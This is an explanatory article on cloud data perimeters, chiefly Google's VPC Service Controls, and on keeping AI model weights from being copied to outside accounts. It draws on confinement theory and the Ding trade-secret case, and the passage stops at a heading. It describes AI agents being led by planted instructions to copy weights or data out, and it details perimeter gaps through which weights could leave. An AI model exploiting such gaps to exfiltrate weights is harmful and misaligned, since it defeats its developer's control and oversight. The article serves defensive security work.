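# Cloud data perimeters and the copying of AI model weights to outside accounts

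## How someone with read access can copy data out of a cloud account

A cloud data perimeter is a set of organisation-wide rules, enforced by the cloud provider, that limit which identities, storage locations and networks may take part in a request to a cloud service. Its main use is to stop a person or program with permission to read an organisation's data from writing it to an account the organisation does not own. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud each offer some version. In its documentation, Google Cloud recommends its version, VPC Service Controls, to organisations that hold highly sensitive intellectual property or regulated data such as payment card records. AI developers belong in the first group because much of what they own is contained in a few very large files.

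Confinement, an older and stricter ideal in computer security than the cloud data perimeter, means that a program or person allowed to read data cannot pass it to anyone unauthorised. It usually relies on mandatory access control, in which a central authority sets access rules that neither users nor data owners can relax. Cloud perimeters resemble confinement in some respects and fall short of it in others, and the details vary by provider. They all address the same problem, which starts with how clouds store files and control access to them.

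### Model weights as files

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the US research institute RAND, describes them as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". A developer stores them as files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model, given suitable chips and software, without the expense of training it. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, said in an interview for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half of his working time "protecting that one file".

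The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up one terabyte (1 TB, or 10¹² bytes) if each parameter is stored in one byte, 2 TB at two bytes each, and 0.5 TB at four bits each. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released to the public in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 TB, or about 0.56 bytes per parameter. This is consistent with the four-bit number format that hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) lists for the model. Four bits per parameter would take up 1.4 TB, and the rest is presumably the scaling factors that such formats need and parts of the model stored at higher precision.

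Sending a terabyte takes a little over 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed between machines in a cloud. A copy between two storage locations in the same cloud does not have to use the customer's connection, because the provider can move the data between its own machines.

### Organisations, accounts and permissions

Cloud customers usually keep files of this size in object storage, a service that stores each file as a named object in a container called a bucket. Programs read and write objects by sending web requests to the service.

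A resource is anything a request acts on, such as a bucket, an encryption key or an entry in a registry of trained models. Resources sit inside an account, which Google calls a project and Azure calls a subscription. A company groups its accounts under an organisation, the top-level container for everything it owns in that cloud. Azure's nearest equivalent is the tenant. A principal is a person, program or service that makes a request and whose identity the cloud checks. An employee's work login is a principal, and so is the identity a training job runs under. An outside account is any account that the organisation holding the weights does not control. It may belong to a supplier, a stranger, or an employee who opened it with a personal credit card.

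Identity and access management controls which requests a cloud service allows. Administrators write policies that permit certain principals to perform certain actions on certain resources. AWS's *Perimeter overview* explains that a principal on AWS starts with no access and needs explicit permission. Some policies attach to the principal and others to the resource. Developers commonly use a policy on the resource to give another account access, and the same mechanism can admit credentials from outside the organisation or even anonymous callers. Access between organisations is a normal feature of the service, because companies share data with suppliers, customers and the public, and a cloud that made this hard would lose business.

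The network gives less protection in the cloud than in a company's own server room. An internal file server has an address on the company's network, and a firewall can block traffic to every other address. A cloud storage service has one public interface for all its customers, at network addresses that they share. The bucket name in the request and the permissions behind it separate one customer's data from another's. A firewall that filters by address has to let the training machines reach the storage service, which also lets them reach any bucket in an outside account, even one created that morning for private use, as easily as the company's own.

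### Two valid permissions and one unauthorised copy

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer runs evaluations of a new model, whose weights are in the employer's bucket A. The engineer also has a personal account with the same cloud provider, which contains bucket B. The engineer could copy the weights from A to B as follows.

1. The engineer, logged in with a work identity, requests the weights from bucket A. The access system finds a policy, which the employer wrote, that lets this principal read this bucket. It allows the request.
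2. The same work identity requests to write a file to bucket B. The policy on B admits it, because the engineer owns B and wrote that policy. The employer's own policies must also let the work identity write to storage, and an administrator who granted that permission for any bucket, without naming particular ones, has already supplied it. The system allows this request too.
3. Bucket B now holds a complete copy. The employer's policies on A have no force over B. If the employer withdraws the engineer's access to A the next day, the copy stays where it is, and the engineer can share it with anyone.

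The system checked separately whether this principal may read A and whether it may write to B, and both were allowed. Ordinary access rules don't specify whether data from A may go to B. No one broke in, and neither policy contains an error in the usual sense. A single copy command goes through the same two checks.

The employer should restrict the work identity's permissions so that it can write only to certain buckets. The engineer can still read data with the work identity and write it with a private one, whose permissions the employer does not set. AWS warns of a related case, in which a principal from another organisation uses the company's network to reach a resource in that other organisation. It advises naming the company's own organisation in the network rule for both the principal and the resource.

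A perimeter is a rough substitute for the missing statement. The provider checks the target of the request and refuses if it is outside the boundary, without following the data from A to B. Google Cloud's documentation describes almost exactly this two-bucket case, in which a copy succeeds if both buckets are in the same perimeter and fails if one of them is outside. The test is crude. It blocks harmless files such as holiday photographs along with model weights, and it lets the engineer copy the weights to any bucket inside the perimeter that they can write to, regardless of who else can read that bucket. It does block the copy in the example, which the permission checks allowed.

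### Who makes the copy

Three sorts of actor can end up making such a request, and the same rule does not work equally well against all of them.

An outsider with stolen credentials usually sends requests from a network that the organisation has never used. A rule that accepts requests only from the organisation's own networks will block them, even though they pass every permission check. Google Cloud lists such access from outside networks among the risks its perimeters mitigate. To get past the rule, the outsider has to gain control of a machine inside the network, which is much harder than buying a leaked password.

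That rule does not stop an insider with legitimate access, because the identity, machine and network are all approved and reading the weights is part of the job. Only the destination distinguishes the copy from ordinary work. An insider can also copy the weights without any cloud request from the storage service to an outside account, for example by downloading them to a laptop.

The remaining actor is a compromised or misbehaving program, such as a software library into which someone has inserted hostile code, a training job that an intruder has taken over, or an AI agent. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with credentials that its operators supply. It might copy weights to an outside account because a document it read contained planted instructions, because it misunderstood its task, or because it was pursuing an aim its operators never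 intended. In each case, the access system receives the same kind of request, from a known principal on an expected network. A rule about the destination works whatever the motive, which is useful because the motive is hard to establish.

A program's network access is easier to restrict than a person's. A training job needs to reach only a few destinations, so administrators can block all others without cutting off anyone's email. But the job may need to read and write the complete weights, which few employees need to do, and it can run through the night at the full speed of the data centre.

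### The Ding case

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is an example of alleged copying by an insider. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres and gave him authorised access to confidential documents about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied material from Google's files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. In its March 2024 announcement of the first charges, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the department alleged that the conversion got the files past Google's data loss prevention system, which monitors and logs certain data transfers.

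Google did detect a later upload. On about 2 December 2023 Ding, then in China, sent more files to a second personal account. By 8 December he was telling a company investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything and did not mention the earlier files. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. This prompted its staff to search his network history, where they found records of the earlier uploads, made in 2022 and 2023. The first of these was by then 19 months old and the last nearly eight.

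A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The trial evidence covered more than two thousand pages of material, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. His lawyers told the jury that he never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to a year in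 prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). By October, Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Controls on the laptop and its browser fit this route. An employer that manages its laptops can block uploads to private accounts, allow cloud logins only with work identities, and inspect what applications send out. A perimeter around the stored files would probably have made little difference. It would have let Ding read them from a company machine because he was authorized to. His later upload used a private identity and went to a private account, so it involved no protected resource. However, if the laptop's traffic passes through a company network that allows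 only the company's own identities to reach the cloud service, that network can block the upload. This does not work for a laptop on a home connection unless the company forces its traffic back through the company network. A Google perimeter also would not have applied if Ding had uploaded the files to an unrelated file-sharing site, because Google Cloud says such a perimeter does not block third-party services on the internet.

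Ding took chip and supercomputer designs, so his case is a limited guide to how weights could be copied. A terabyte of weights is too large to pass through a note-taking application, as a design document can, and would take more than four and a half days to upload over a home connection at 20 megabits per second. Weights mostly stay in buckets and on the machines that train and run the model, where connections are fast and many of the principals are programs. Data copied between two buckets need not pass through a laptop, so the laptop rules that suit Ding's route don't apply, and the employer has to rely on checks inside the cloud.

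## Confinement and mandatory access control as the standard of comparison

In the two-bucket example, the engineer owned bucket B and so decided where the weights went and who could read the copy. This is discretionary access control, in which people who hold data can share it at their own discretion. Mandatory access control gives that decision to a central authority.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both discretionary and mandatory access control in its catalogue of security controls. Under the discretionary entry, which myctrl.tools reproduces, a person or program with access to information may pass it to others, grant its own privileges to others, choose the security attributes of new files, or change the access rules. A security attribute is a marking, such as "restricted", that the rules check. Under the mandatory entry, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's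 *AC-3(3)*, such a person or program may not pass information to anyone unauthorised, grant its privileges to others, or choose or alter security attributes. Without the ban on choosing attributes, someone with access to the weights could save them as a new file and mark it public.

The two kinds of control can operate together, in which case a request has to pass both. Suppose the employer's security team forbids every work identity from writing outside the organisation. The policies on both buckets still allow the copy, but the write to B fails. Asking a colleague to make the copy doesn't help, because the same rule applies to the colleague.

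### What it means to confine a program

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. The customer can restrict what the service reads, but the service must read some data to be useful, and it may then send that data to the service's owner. An AI developer is in the same position when it runs a third-party software library in a training job that can read the weights.

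Lampson listed the ways such a program could leak data. The service could write the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory for the owner to collect later, which is the 1973 equivalent of the cloud copy. It could also send its owner a message, or store the data and return it when the owner next calls the service. More subtly, it could encode data in the bill it sends for its work. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Even at 100 bits per bill, leaking a one-terabyte file would take 80 billion bills, although three would be enough for a 256-bit encryption key. Covert channels, such as a program's effect on the load of a shared machine, still limit every confinement system.

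Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered this rule impractical. His weaker rule allows such calls, but the system must also confine any called program that the customer does not trust. Nothing can confine the supervisor, the part of the operating system that runs everything else, so the customer has to trust it. In a cloud, the provider's own software has this role, so a perimeter can confine a customer's staff and programs but not the provider that enforces it.

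### Labels and permitted flows

Confinement needs a rule for deciding which destinations are acceptable. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a series of reports that supplied one for military computers. Their model gives every file and every running program a label, such as "secret" or "unclassified". If L(x) stands for the label of x, and ≥ means "at or above", the model has two main rules:

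- A program p may read a file f only if L(p) ≥ L(f). This is "no reading up".
- A program p may write to a file f only if L(f) ≥ L(p). This is "no writing down".

The second rule is less obvious because it stops a highly cleared program from doing something that a program with no clearance may do. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974), a later volume in the series, explains that a program that can read a secret file while writing to an unclassified one might put secret material into it. The system would still list that file as unclassified, so its records would no longer show where the secret material was. The two rules together prevent this. If a program p reads file a and writes to file b, then L(b) ≥ L(p) ≥ L(a), so b is labelled at least as high as a.

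The model's second rule is usually taken to apply to programs, not to the people who run them. A cleared officer can always repeat a secret aloud, and the military relies on vetting to prevent that. But nobody can memorise a terabyte of model weights, so an insider who wants to take them has to use a program, and rules that bind programs also bind the insider.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, generalised the scheme. Her labels need not be ranks. They can be sets, so that a file combining medical and financial records has the label {medical, financial} and may go only to places approved for both. The labels form a lattice, which means that any two have a lowest label at or above both of them, their "join", written ⊕. If a program computes a result from inputs a₁ to aₙ, the result may flow to b only if

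L(b) ≥ L(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ L(aₙ).

Denning's rule separates the right to read data from the right to pass it on, a distinction that the permission checks on buckets A and B lacked. If each operation obeys the rule, every sequence of operations does too. A cloud provider that checks requests one at a time can therefore enforce a lattice without tracing data from A to B, as long as every place that holds data has the right label and every movement of data passes a check.

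Labels do little without the write rule. Denning noted an apparent flaw in ADEPT-50, an early time-sharing system with military labels. According to the system's published description, a program with top secret clearance could write to an existing file of a lower class, so it could transfer top secret data to an unclassified file, much as the engineer could copy weights to bucket B.

### A perimeter as two labels

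The simplest useful lattice has two labels, high and low. Under the rules set out in Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993), data may flow from low to high or between equal labels, but not from high to low. Anything computed from a mixture of high and low data is labeled high.

For a cloud perimeter, high means inside and low means outside. The organisation's buckets and training jobs are inside. Everyone else's accounts and the public internet are outside, although the organisation can extend the boundary to include a supplier's account. The table compares this lattice with a simple perimeter that checks only the target of each cloud request.

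| Flow | Two-label lattice | Simple perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Inside bucket to another inside bucket | Allowed | Allowed |
| Outside bucket to an inside bucket | Allowed | Refused if the rule covers reads as well as writes |
| Exact copy of the weights to an outside bucket | Forbidden | Refused |
| Transformed copy of the weights to an outside bucket | Forbidden | Refused |
| Harmless file from an inside program to an outside bucket | Forbidden | Refused |
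| Weights to an employee's laptop, then to an outside site | Forbidden | Second step not checked |
| A model's answers to members of the public | Forbidden without an exception | Not checked if they leave by an ordinary web connection |

A program that has read the weights could compress them, encrypt them, round the numbers to save space, or split the file into pieces, and none of the results would match the original byte for byte. Denning's rule labels them all high because the program computed them from high data. The simple perimeter also blocks them all, because it ignores a file's contents. A tool that inspects contents has to recognise the material in every form, including PDF conversions like those in the Ding case.

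The lattice also requires the refusal of harmless files. Sandhu argued that a system which does not know what a program does has to assume that anything the program reads may end up in anything it writes. A program can even pass on information by not writing. Denning's example is the instruction "if a = 0 then set b to 0". If b starts out as something other than 0, anyone who looks at it afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the instruction left b unchanged. Analyzing the program can justify a less strict rule. Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, presented a method for proving that a program's nonconfidential outputs do not depend on its confidential inputs. A developer with such a proof could let the program write outside, but for most software the developer has none, so the worst-case rule applies.

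Applied strictly, the lattice would also prevent an AI company from serving outside customers. A model computes its answers from its weights, so every answer is high data. Bell handled this kind of problem by exempting trusted programs from the no-writing-down rule if someone had shown that they would not mix information of different levels. Sandhu described a "sanitizing" process that may pass material from high to low when no direct flow is allowed, and noted that designers usually treat it as an exception outside the lattice. The software that serves a model to the public is an exception of this kind. It reads all the weights and is permanently connected to the outside, so the developer has to be sure that it sends out only answers.

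If the employer makes an exception that allows copies to a supplier's account, and the supplier may write anywhere, the weights can reach any account in the cloud in two steps, even though each step obeys an approved rule. In lattice terms, the supplier's account must carry the high label and obey the same write rule. Otherwise, the employer has in effect allowed a flow from high to low.

### Labels on places and labels on data

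A data perimeter labels accounts rather than the files in them, so a file is inside the perimeter only because an administrator has put its account there. A label on the data itself would stay with the weights and everything derived from them, including compressed copies, fine-tuned versions and backups, wherever they were stored.

Denning distinguished static binding from dynamic binding. With static binding, a container has a fixed label, and the system refuses data that the label does not allow. With dynamic binding, the container's label changes with its contents, so a bucket would become restricted when someone copied the weights into it. Denning thought a purely dynamic system impractical. If users' labels also changed with what they read, an unclassified user could raise their own clearance by opening a top secret file.

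Older mandatory systems mostly labelled containers too. Multics, a time-sharing operating system, stored information in labelled segments. According to the *Multics Design Document MDD-002*, a label could change only through special privilege or when the object went back to the system, which for a segment meant deletion. Labels on places can therefore give most of the protection that labels on data would, but only if every place the data can reach has a label and the system checks every movement between them. An operating system can nearly meet these conditions on a single machine, but a cloud provider cannot, because it doesn't control a rival's cloud or a laptop at home.

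Place labels can fail in two ways. The weights can leave by a route that the perimeter does not check, after which nothing marks them as restricted. The label can also change while the weights stay where they are, for example when an administrator removes an account from the perimeter without emptying it first. Ordinary Multics users could not do the equivalent, because they could remove a segment's label only by deleting the segment.

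A single "inside" label does not show who can read each bucket, so the organisation may want to put the weights in a smaller perimeter of their own. This amounts to adding a third label above the other two.

Data can also pass between one person's identities. Sandhu assumes that each person has exactly one identity known to the system, but he observed that real systems often violate this. In a public cloud, anyone can open a second account. An engineer's private identity is outside the perimeter and cannot read the weights, while the work identity is inside and cannot write to a private bucket, so the two rules hold for each identity separately. They fail only if both identities can use the same unlabelled place, usually the engineer's laptop.

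### Five conditions for mandatory confinement

Labels and flow rules describe what a system should allow, but the computer must also enforce them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, addressed this problem. At the time, most protection consisted of a barrier around the machine and its users, which did nothing to stop a malicious user with legitimate access. Anderson's panel proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The monitor must be tamperproof, run on every such attempt, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

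These requirements, together with the ban on reader discretion and Denning's rule for derived data, give a standard for judging cloud perimeters. A perimeter amounts to mandatory confinement of model weights if it meets five conditions:

1. No user discretion: people and programs that may read the weights cannot choose to send them outside.
2. Protection that follows the data: copies and derived versions stay restricted wherever they go.
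3. Complete coverage: the perimeter checks every path by which the weights could leave.
4. Tamper resistance: the people and programs it confines cannot change, suspend or remove it.
5. Checkability: the organisation can establish that the perimeter does what it is meant to do.

The first four prevent a reader of the weights from getting them out, and checkability gives the organisation grounds to believe that they do. This argument depends on Anderson's assumptions that the system identifies its users correctly, that the buildings are secure and that the hardware works.

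A data perimeter is only advisory if those who can read the data can also choose to let it out. If each project team can grant its own exceptions, for example, a program running under a team member's identity can grant them too, even when everyone on the team is honest. That program might be an AI agent acting on planted instructions.

Protection has to follow the data because people routinely copy and convert files in their work. A rule that restricted only the original weights file would let someone move a copy with rounded numbers anywhere, and that copy might run nearly as well. A perimeter can protect derived copies indirectly by keeping them all in labelled places, but it then depends heavily on covering every place a copy could be stored.

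Every path has to be checked because a single unchecked one is enough to copy out the whole file. Anderson added that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to be as tamper-proof and analysable as the rest. His example was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but programs had to call on GCOS for basic functions such as input and output, and most of GCOS ran with that hardware check switched off. A cloud service exempt from the perimeter has a similar status, and the customer can rarely inspect it.

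Tamper resistance is hard to define. McLean (1987) used an imaginary computer, System Z, to test the Bell-LaPadula model. When anyone requests access to anything, System Z lowers every label to the bottom level and grants the request. This never breaks the model's rules on reading and writing, because those rules forbid nothing once all the labels are the same. McLean showed that the model contains no principle against changing labels, and that one of the rules for its use on Multics allows such changes. Changing a cloud perimeter's policy is equivalent to lowering a label, so the perimeter does not confine an engineer who can both read the weights and edit the policy.

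Checkability differs from the others because a perimeter might work perfectly without anyone being able to show it, and the organisation would then have no good reason to rely on it. Anderson was sceptical of "tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a system, because a failed attempt proves only that those particular people did not find a way in. GCOS III and its supporting software had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which he considered far too many for complete analysis. Permission rules can also be hard to check. Denning cited a result by Harrison and colleagues that in a general system of access rights it may be undecidable whether a right can leak to a particular program, meaning that no procedure answers the question in every case. A two-label rule is much easier to check, but a cloud customer can check only the rules it has written and has to trust the provider's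 much larger software to enforce them.

### Why the comparison is one of degree

An objection to this standard is that it is unfair to demand perfection of a cloud product when no deployed mandatory system has met all five conditions perfectly. The historical evidence gives this objection considerable support. Bell exempted trusted programs from the write rule. Multics allowed privileged label changes, and McLean thought a model without them would be too restrictive. Anderson found that every system commercially available in 1972 was open to criticisms like those he made of GCOS III.

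Government evaluators accepted that real systems fall short by different amounts. NCSC's *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems* (1992) describes US criteria that graded systems, from lowest to highest, as D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 or A1. The four grades from B1 up required mandatory controls, and the higher ones required stronger evidence that the controls worked. NIST's current idea of mandatory control is broader than its military origins. An older version of NIST's catalogue, reproduced by STIG Viewer, says the term is not limited to historical uses such as the Bell-LaPadula model. A lack of military labels therefore does not disqualify a cloud perimeter.

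The objection is right about perfection, but it doesn't follow that strength on one condition makes up for weakness on another. A thief can use an unchecked path for large files just as easily when the perimeter's policies can't be edited. How much a gap matters also depends on which machines can use it and how fast. A path open only to a laptop on a home connection, which needs days to send a terabyte, is a smaller gap than one open to the machines that train the model, which need minutes.

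## Google Cloud: service perimeters, their exceptions and bridges

VPC Service Controls is named after the virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network that a customer sets up inside Google's data centres. It checks requests to Google's own services, such as Cloud Storage, rather than filtering network packets as a firewall does. For each request, it checks whether the client (the program sending the request) and every resource involved are inside the perimeter.

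### Drawing the boundary

According to Google Cloud's *Service perimeter details and configuration*, an administrator first creates an access policy, which holds the organisation's perimeters. One policy covers the whole organisation, and additional "scoped" policies can cover particular folders, which are groups of projects (Google's word for accounts). The administrator then creates a perimeter and lists its members, which are projects and VPC networks. A project can belong to only one perimeter.

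In September 2026, Google Cloud's *Manage service perimeters* still listed only projects and networks as possible members of a perimeter. A new project therefore started outside the perimeter. Nobody inside could copy weights to it, but a model trained there had no protection until an administrator added the project. An update in October removed this delay. *Google updates VPC Service Controls with new policy tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that administrators can now make a folder a member, and every project in it inherits the perimeter, including projects created later. Moving a project also changes its membership, so anyone with permission to move projects can now, in effect, change which perimeter covers them.

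The perimeter checks requests only to the services on its list of restricted services. If the list includes Cloud Storage but omits BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, requests to BigQuery cross the boundary freely. Packt's *Best practices for VPC Service Controls* advises customers to list every service the product can protect, although it cannot protect all of Google's services.

The perimeter check is separate from the permission check, and a request has to pass both. If the owner of a weights bucket makes it public by mistake, strangers on the internet still can't read it, because the perimeter blocks requests from outside. Conversely, an exception in the perimeter doesn't give anyone permission to read a bucket. The perimeter works like a mandatory rule on top of discretionary ones.

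### Which clients count as inside

Whether a client is inside the perimeter depends on its network, not its login. A virtual machine on a member network is inside. So is a machine in the company's own building if it reaches Google through a private connection that ends in a member network. An engineer who logs in to a work account from a café is outside.

Switching to a private identity on a machine inside the perimeter therefore does not help the engineer in the two-bucket example. The write still goes from a client inside the perimeter to a bucket outside it, so the perimeter blocks it.

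The machine's requests have to travel by a route that the organisation controls. Google offers a restricted range of four network addresses, which it does not announce to the internet. The range gives access to the services that a perimeter can protect and, according to Google Cloud, several others that those services depend on. Administrators send requests to this range and block other routes. Google Cloud's *Set up a VPC Service Controls perimeter for a Virtual Private Cloud* requires network rules that deny traffic to external services, because the perimeter doesn't supply such rules.

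Another setting, VPC accessible services, limits which Google services the machines can reach. In an example from Google Cloud, a network needs only Cloud Storage but can also reach databases in the same perimeter. If the administrator allows only Cloud Storage, the network can no longer reach the databases, and the limit also applies to any project added to the perimeter later. A training job that reads weights and saves new versions may need little beyond storage and logging, so a developer could allow it very few services.

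Some jobs need a Google service that the restricted range doesn't carry, so they have to use a wider private route that carries both protected and unprotected services. Since 6 August 2026, according to Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls release notes*, administrators have been able to limit that route with service patterns, which specify which Google interfaces the machines may call. Lagonsin adds that the feature can attach a header to outgoing requests to help restrict them to authorised organisations' resources. Google offers this as an alternative to running a proxy, a separate server that inspects and forwards requests. The feature gives the developer some control over services that the perimeter does not check.

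### Ingress and egress rules

Few organisations can work with a completely closed perimeter. Even Google's web console stops working for protected resources until an administrator makes an exception for its users. The two main kinds of exception are ingress rules, which let a client outside the perimeter reach a resource inside it, and egress rules, which let a request involve a resource outside it.

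Both names refer to the direction of the request. Google Cloud's *Ingress and egress rules* states that the definitions do not depend on which way data moves, and for a weights bucket the two directions often differ:

| Request | Exception needed | Direction of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Outside client reads an inside bucket | Ingress | Out |
| Outside client writes to an inside bucket | Ingress | In |
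| Inside client reads an outside bucket | Egress | In |
| Inside client writes to an outside bucket | Egress | Out |

An administrator who looks only at egress rules for ways to lose the weights will miss the first row.

Each rule has a "from" block, which describes the client, and a "to" block, which describes the services and resources. The main fields are:

| Field | In an ingress rule | In an egress rule |
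|---|---|---|
| `identityType` or `identities` | A broad class of principals, or a list of named ones | The same |
| `sources` | The outside projects, networks or access levels from which requests may come | Optional; inside projects or access levels |
| `sourceRestriction` | Not used | Switches the `sources` field on or off |
| `operations` or `roles` | The services and methods that the client may use, or roles that stand for them | The same |
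| `resources` | Projects inside the perimeter | Projects outside the perimeter |

An access level is a named set of conditions on a request, such as the network addresses it may come from, its location or the type of device. On its own, an access level can only let outside requests into the perimeter. To allow a request to an outside resource, an administrator needs an egress rule, as Google Cloud's *Control MCP use in a VPC Service Controls perimeter* explains. An egress rule can use an access level to limit which clients it covers.

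Several fields in perimeter rules allow more access than they appear to. `ANY_SERVICE_ACCOUNT` covers every service account (an identity for programs) in any organisation, and `ANY_IDENTITY` also covers callers who have not logged in. In an egress rule, the perimeter ignores `sources` unless the administrator also turns on `sourceRestriction`. Without that setting, a rule meant for one evaluation project could apply to every machine in the perimeter. The option to name a source project in an egress rule became generally available only in February 2025.

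The perimeter allows a request if any one rule of the required kind matches it, so adding a narrow rule does not restrict a broad one. Rules apply to whole projects and cannot select resources by label. An exception for one bucket in a supplier's project therefore also covers the supplier's other buckets in that project. An ingress rule for a harmless bucket also covers the weights if both are in the same project, which is a good reason to keep the weights in a separate project.

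Two additions to these fields became generally available in 2026. On 30 April, after a preview that began in March 2025, Google fully released the option to name a role (a bundle of permissions) in a rule instead of listing methods or permissions one by one. This makes rules shorter, but a reviewer has to know what the role contains. A rule cannot name a custom role defined inside a project, so a project's administrators can't widen the rule by redefining such a role.

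On 29 June, Google made agent identities generally available in perimeter rules, so an administrator can now write an exception for a particular AI agent or set of agents. Bhangale, a product manager at Google Cloud, points out in *Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails* (2026) that the organisation can also withdraw a compromised agent's access at the perimeter. Rules based on agent identity are more precise than rules for a service account that several programs share, but they do not make an agent more trustworthy.

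### Four requests involving a weights bucket

Suppose a developer keeps its weights in bucket A, in a project inside the perimeter. The developer's training machines are on a member network, and Cloud Storage is on the restricted list. Every identity below has the permissions it needs on the buckets, so only the perimeter can stop a request.

**A copy within the perimeter.** A training job copies the weights from A to a backup bucket in another member project. The request succeeds without an exception because the client and both buckets are inside the perimeter.

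Suppose an engineer on a training machine inside the perimeter tries to copy the weights from a bucket inside the perimeter to bucket B, which is in a private project outside it. The request needs an egress rule that covers B's project. No such rule exists, so the copy fails. If the engineer sends the same command from a network outside the perimeter, the request also needs an ingress rule, because the client is outside too.

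Bhangale gives a similar case, in which an attacker directs an AI agent to copy a BigQuery dataset to an unauthorised project. The firewall detects only normal encrypted traffic to BigQuery, and the permission system recognises an authorised service account, but the perimeter blocks the request because of its destination. Bhangale also writes that the product would stop a hijacked agent from sending data to an external webhook, an address on another server that accepts incoming data. That claim is too broad, because a perimeter does not block traffic to third-party servers. The developer needs outbound network rules for that.

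**A download to an approved laptop.** The developer has written an ingress rule that allows company laptops to use every storage method on A's project, with an access level that checks their network address and device. When an engineer downloads the weights to one of these laptops, the request is ingress because the client is outside the perimeter and the bucket is inside. The rule allows it even though the weights leave the perimeter. No egress rule applies, because the request involves no Google resource outside the perimeter. If the engineer then uploads the file to B over a home connection, the perimeter does not apply to the request, because both the client and the bucket are outside it.

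The developer can prevent the download by omitting either A's project or the method that reads objects from the laptop rule. The engineers could still start jobs on machines inside the perimeter and see the results, and most evaluation work can probably be done that way.

If a training job inside the perimeter reads a dataset from another organisation's bucket, the request counts as egress because the bucket is outside the perimeter, even though the data comes in. The perimeter blocks the request until an administrator writes an egress rule for the other organisation's project. The risk the rule creates depends on the methods it allows.

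### Exceptions that let data move one way

Google Cloud's *Secure data exchange with ingress and egress rules* gives a rule for nearly this case. The rule lets any identity in the perimeter fetch objects from one outside project, using only the method `google.storage.objects.get`. A training job can therefore read the dataset, but the perimeter blocks it from saving a file in the outside project, because creating an object requires a different method. Storage data can move into the perimeter but not out, apart from the few bytes in the request itself.

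If the administrator replaces that method with an asterisk, which stands for all methods, the job can still read the dataset, but it can also write the weights to the outside project, limited only by the permissions that project's owner sets. The two rules look almost the same, and a legitimate training job would work equally well under either, so nobody is likely to notice the difference in daily use.

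Google Cloud uses the broad form in a sample rule for AI agents. The rule names one agent and one outside project, and uses an asterisk to allow every Cloud Storage method. Naming the agent keeps other programs from using the exception. But if that agent can read the weights, planted instructions could make it write them to the outside project, and the perimeter would allow it. The sample is only an illustration, and a customer who only wants the agent to fetch files should replace the asterisk with the read method.

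Conversely, an ingress rule can allow outside clients to write but not read. In Google Cloud's example, a partner's machines can only create objects in a bucket inside the perimeter. With read-only egress and write-only ingress, data can enter the perimeter but cannot leave through these exceptions. Such a perimeter matches the two-label lattice, unlike one that refuses all crossings. Google Cloud lists a very similar aim that an administrator might have, which is to let clients with access to sensitive data read public datasets but not write to them. This is essentially Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing down.

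A "read-only" condition is safe only in an egress rule, because in an ingress rule it still lets an outside client take data out. For example, Google Cloud's sample ingress rule for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to call tools, lets clients on a company network use read-only BigQuery tools inside the perimeter. This keeps an agent from altering or deleting data, but the agent can still copy the data out. For model weights, copying is the greater danger, because the developer mainly wants to keep them secret.

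Method limits also work better for some services than for others. Cloud Storage has separate methods for reading and creating objects. In Google's example for virtual machines, the rule that lets a customer use an outside disk image has to allow the method that creates a machine, so the method's name doesn't reliably show where data goes. BigQuery rules use permissions instead, because a single BigQuery method can do different things to several resources. Some services do not support limits by method, so the administrator must allow the whole service or none of it.

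When a request involves more than one perimeter, all of them must allow it. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a client and bucket a are in perimeter A, and bucket b is in perimeter B. To copy objects between the buckets in both directions, the client needs three exceptions: an egress rule in A for bucket b, an egress rule in B for bucket a, and an ingress rule in B for the client. A company can therefore keep its weights in a separate perimeter, so that a careless exception in its general perimeter doesn't expose them. The requirement adds no protection when the destination is a private project with no perimeter, because only the company's own rules apply.

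### Perimeter bridges

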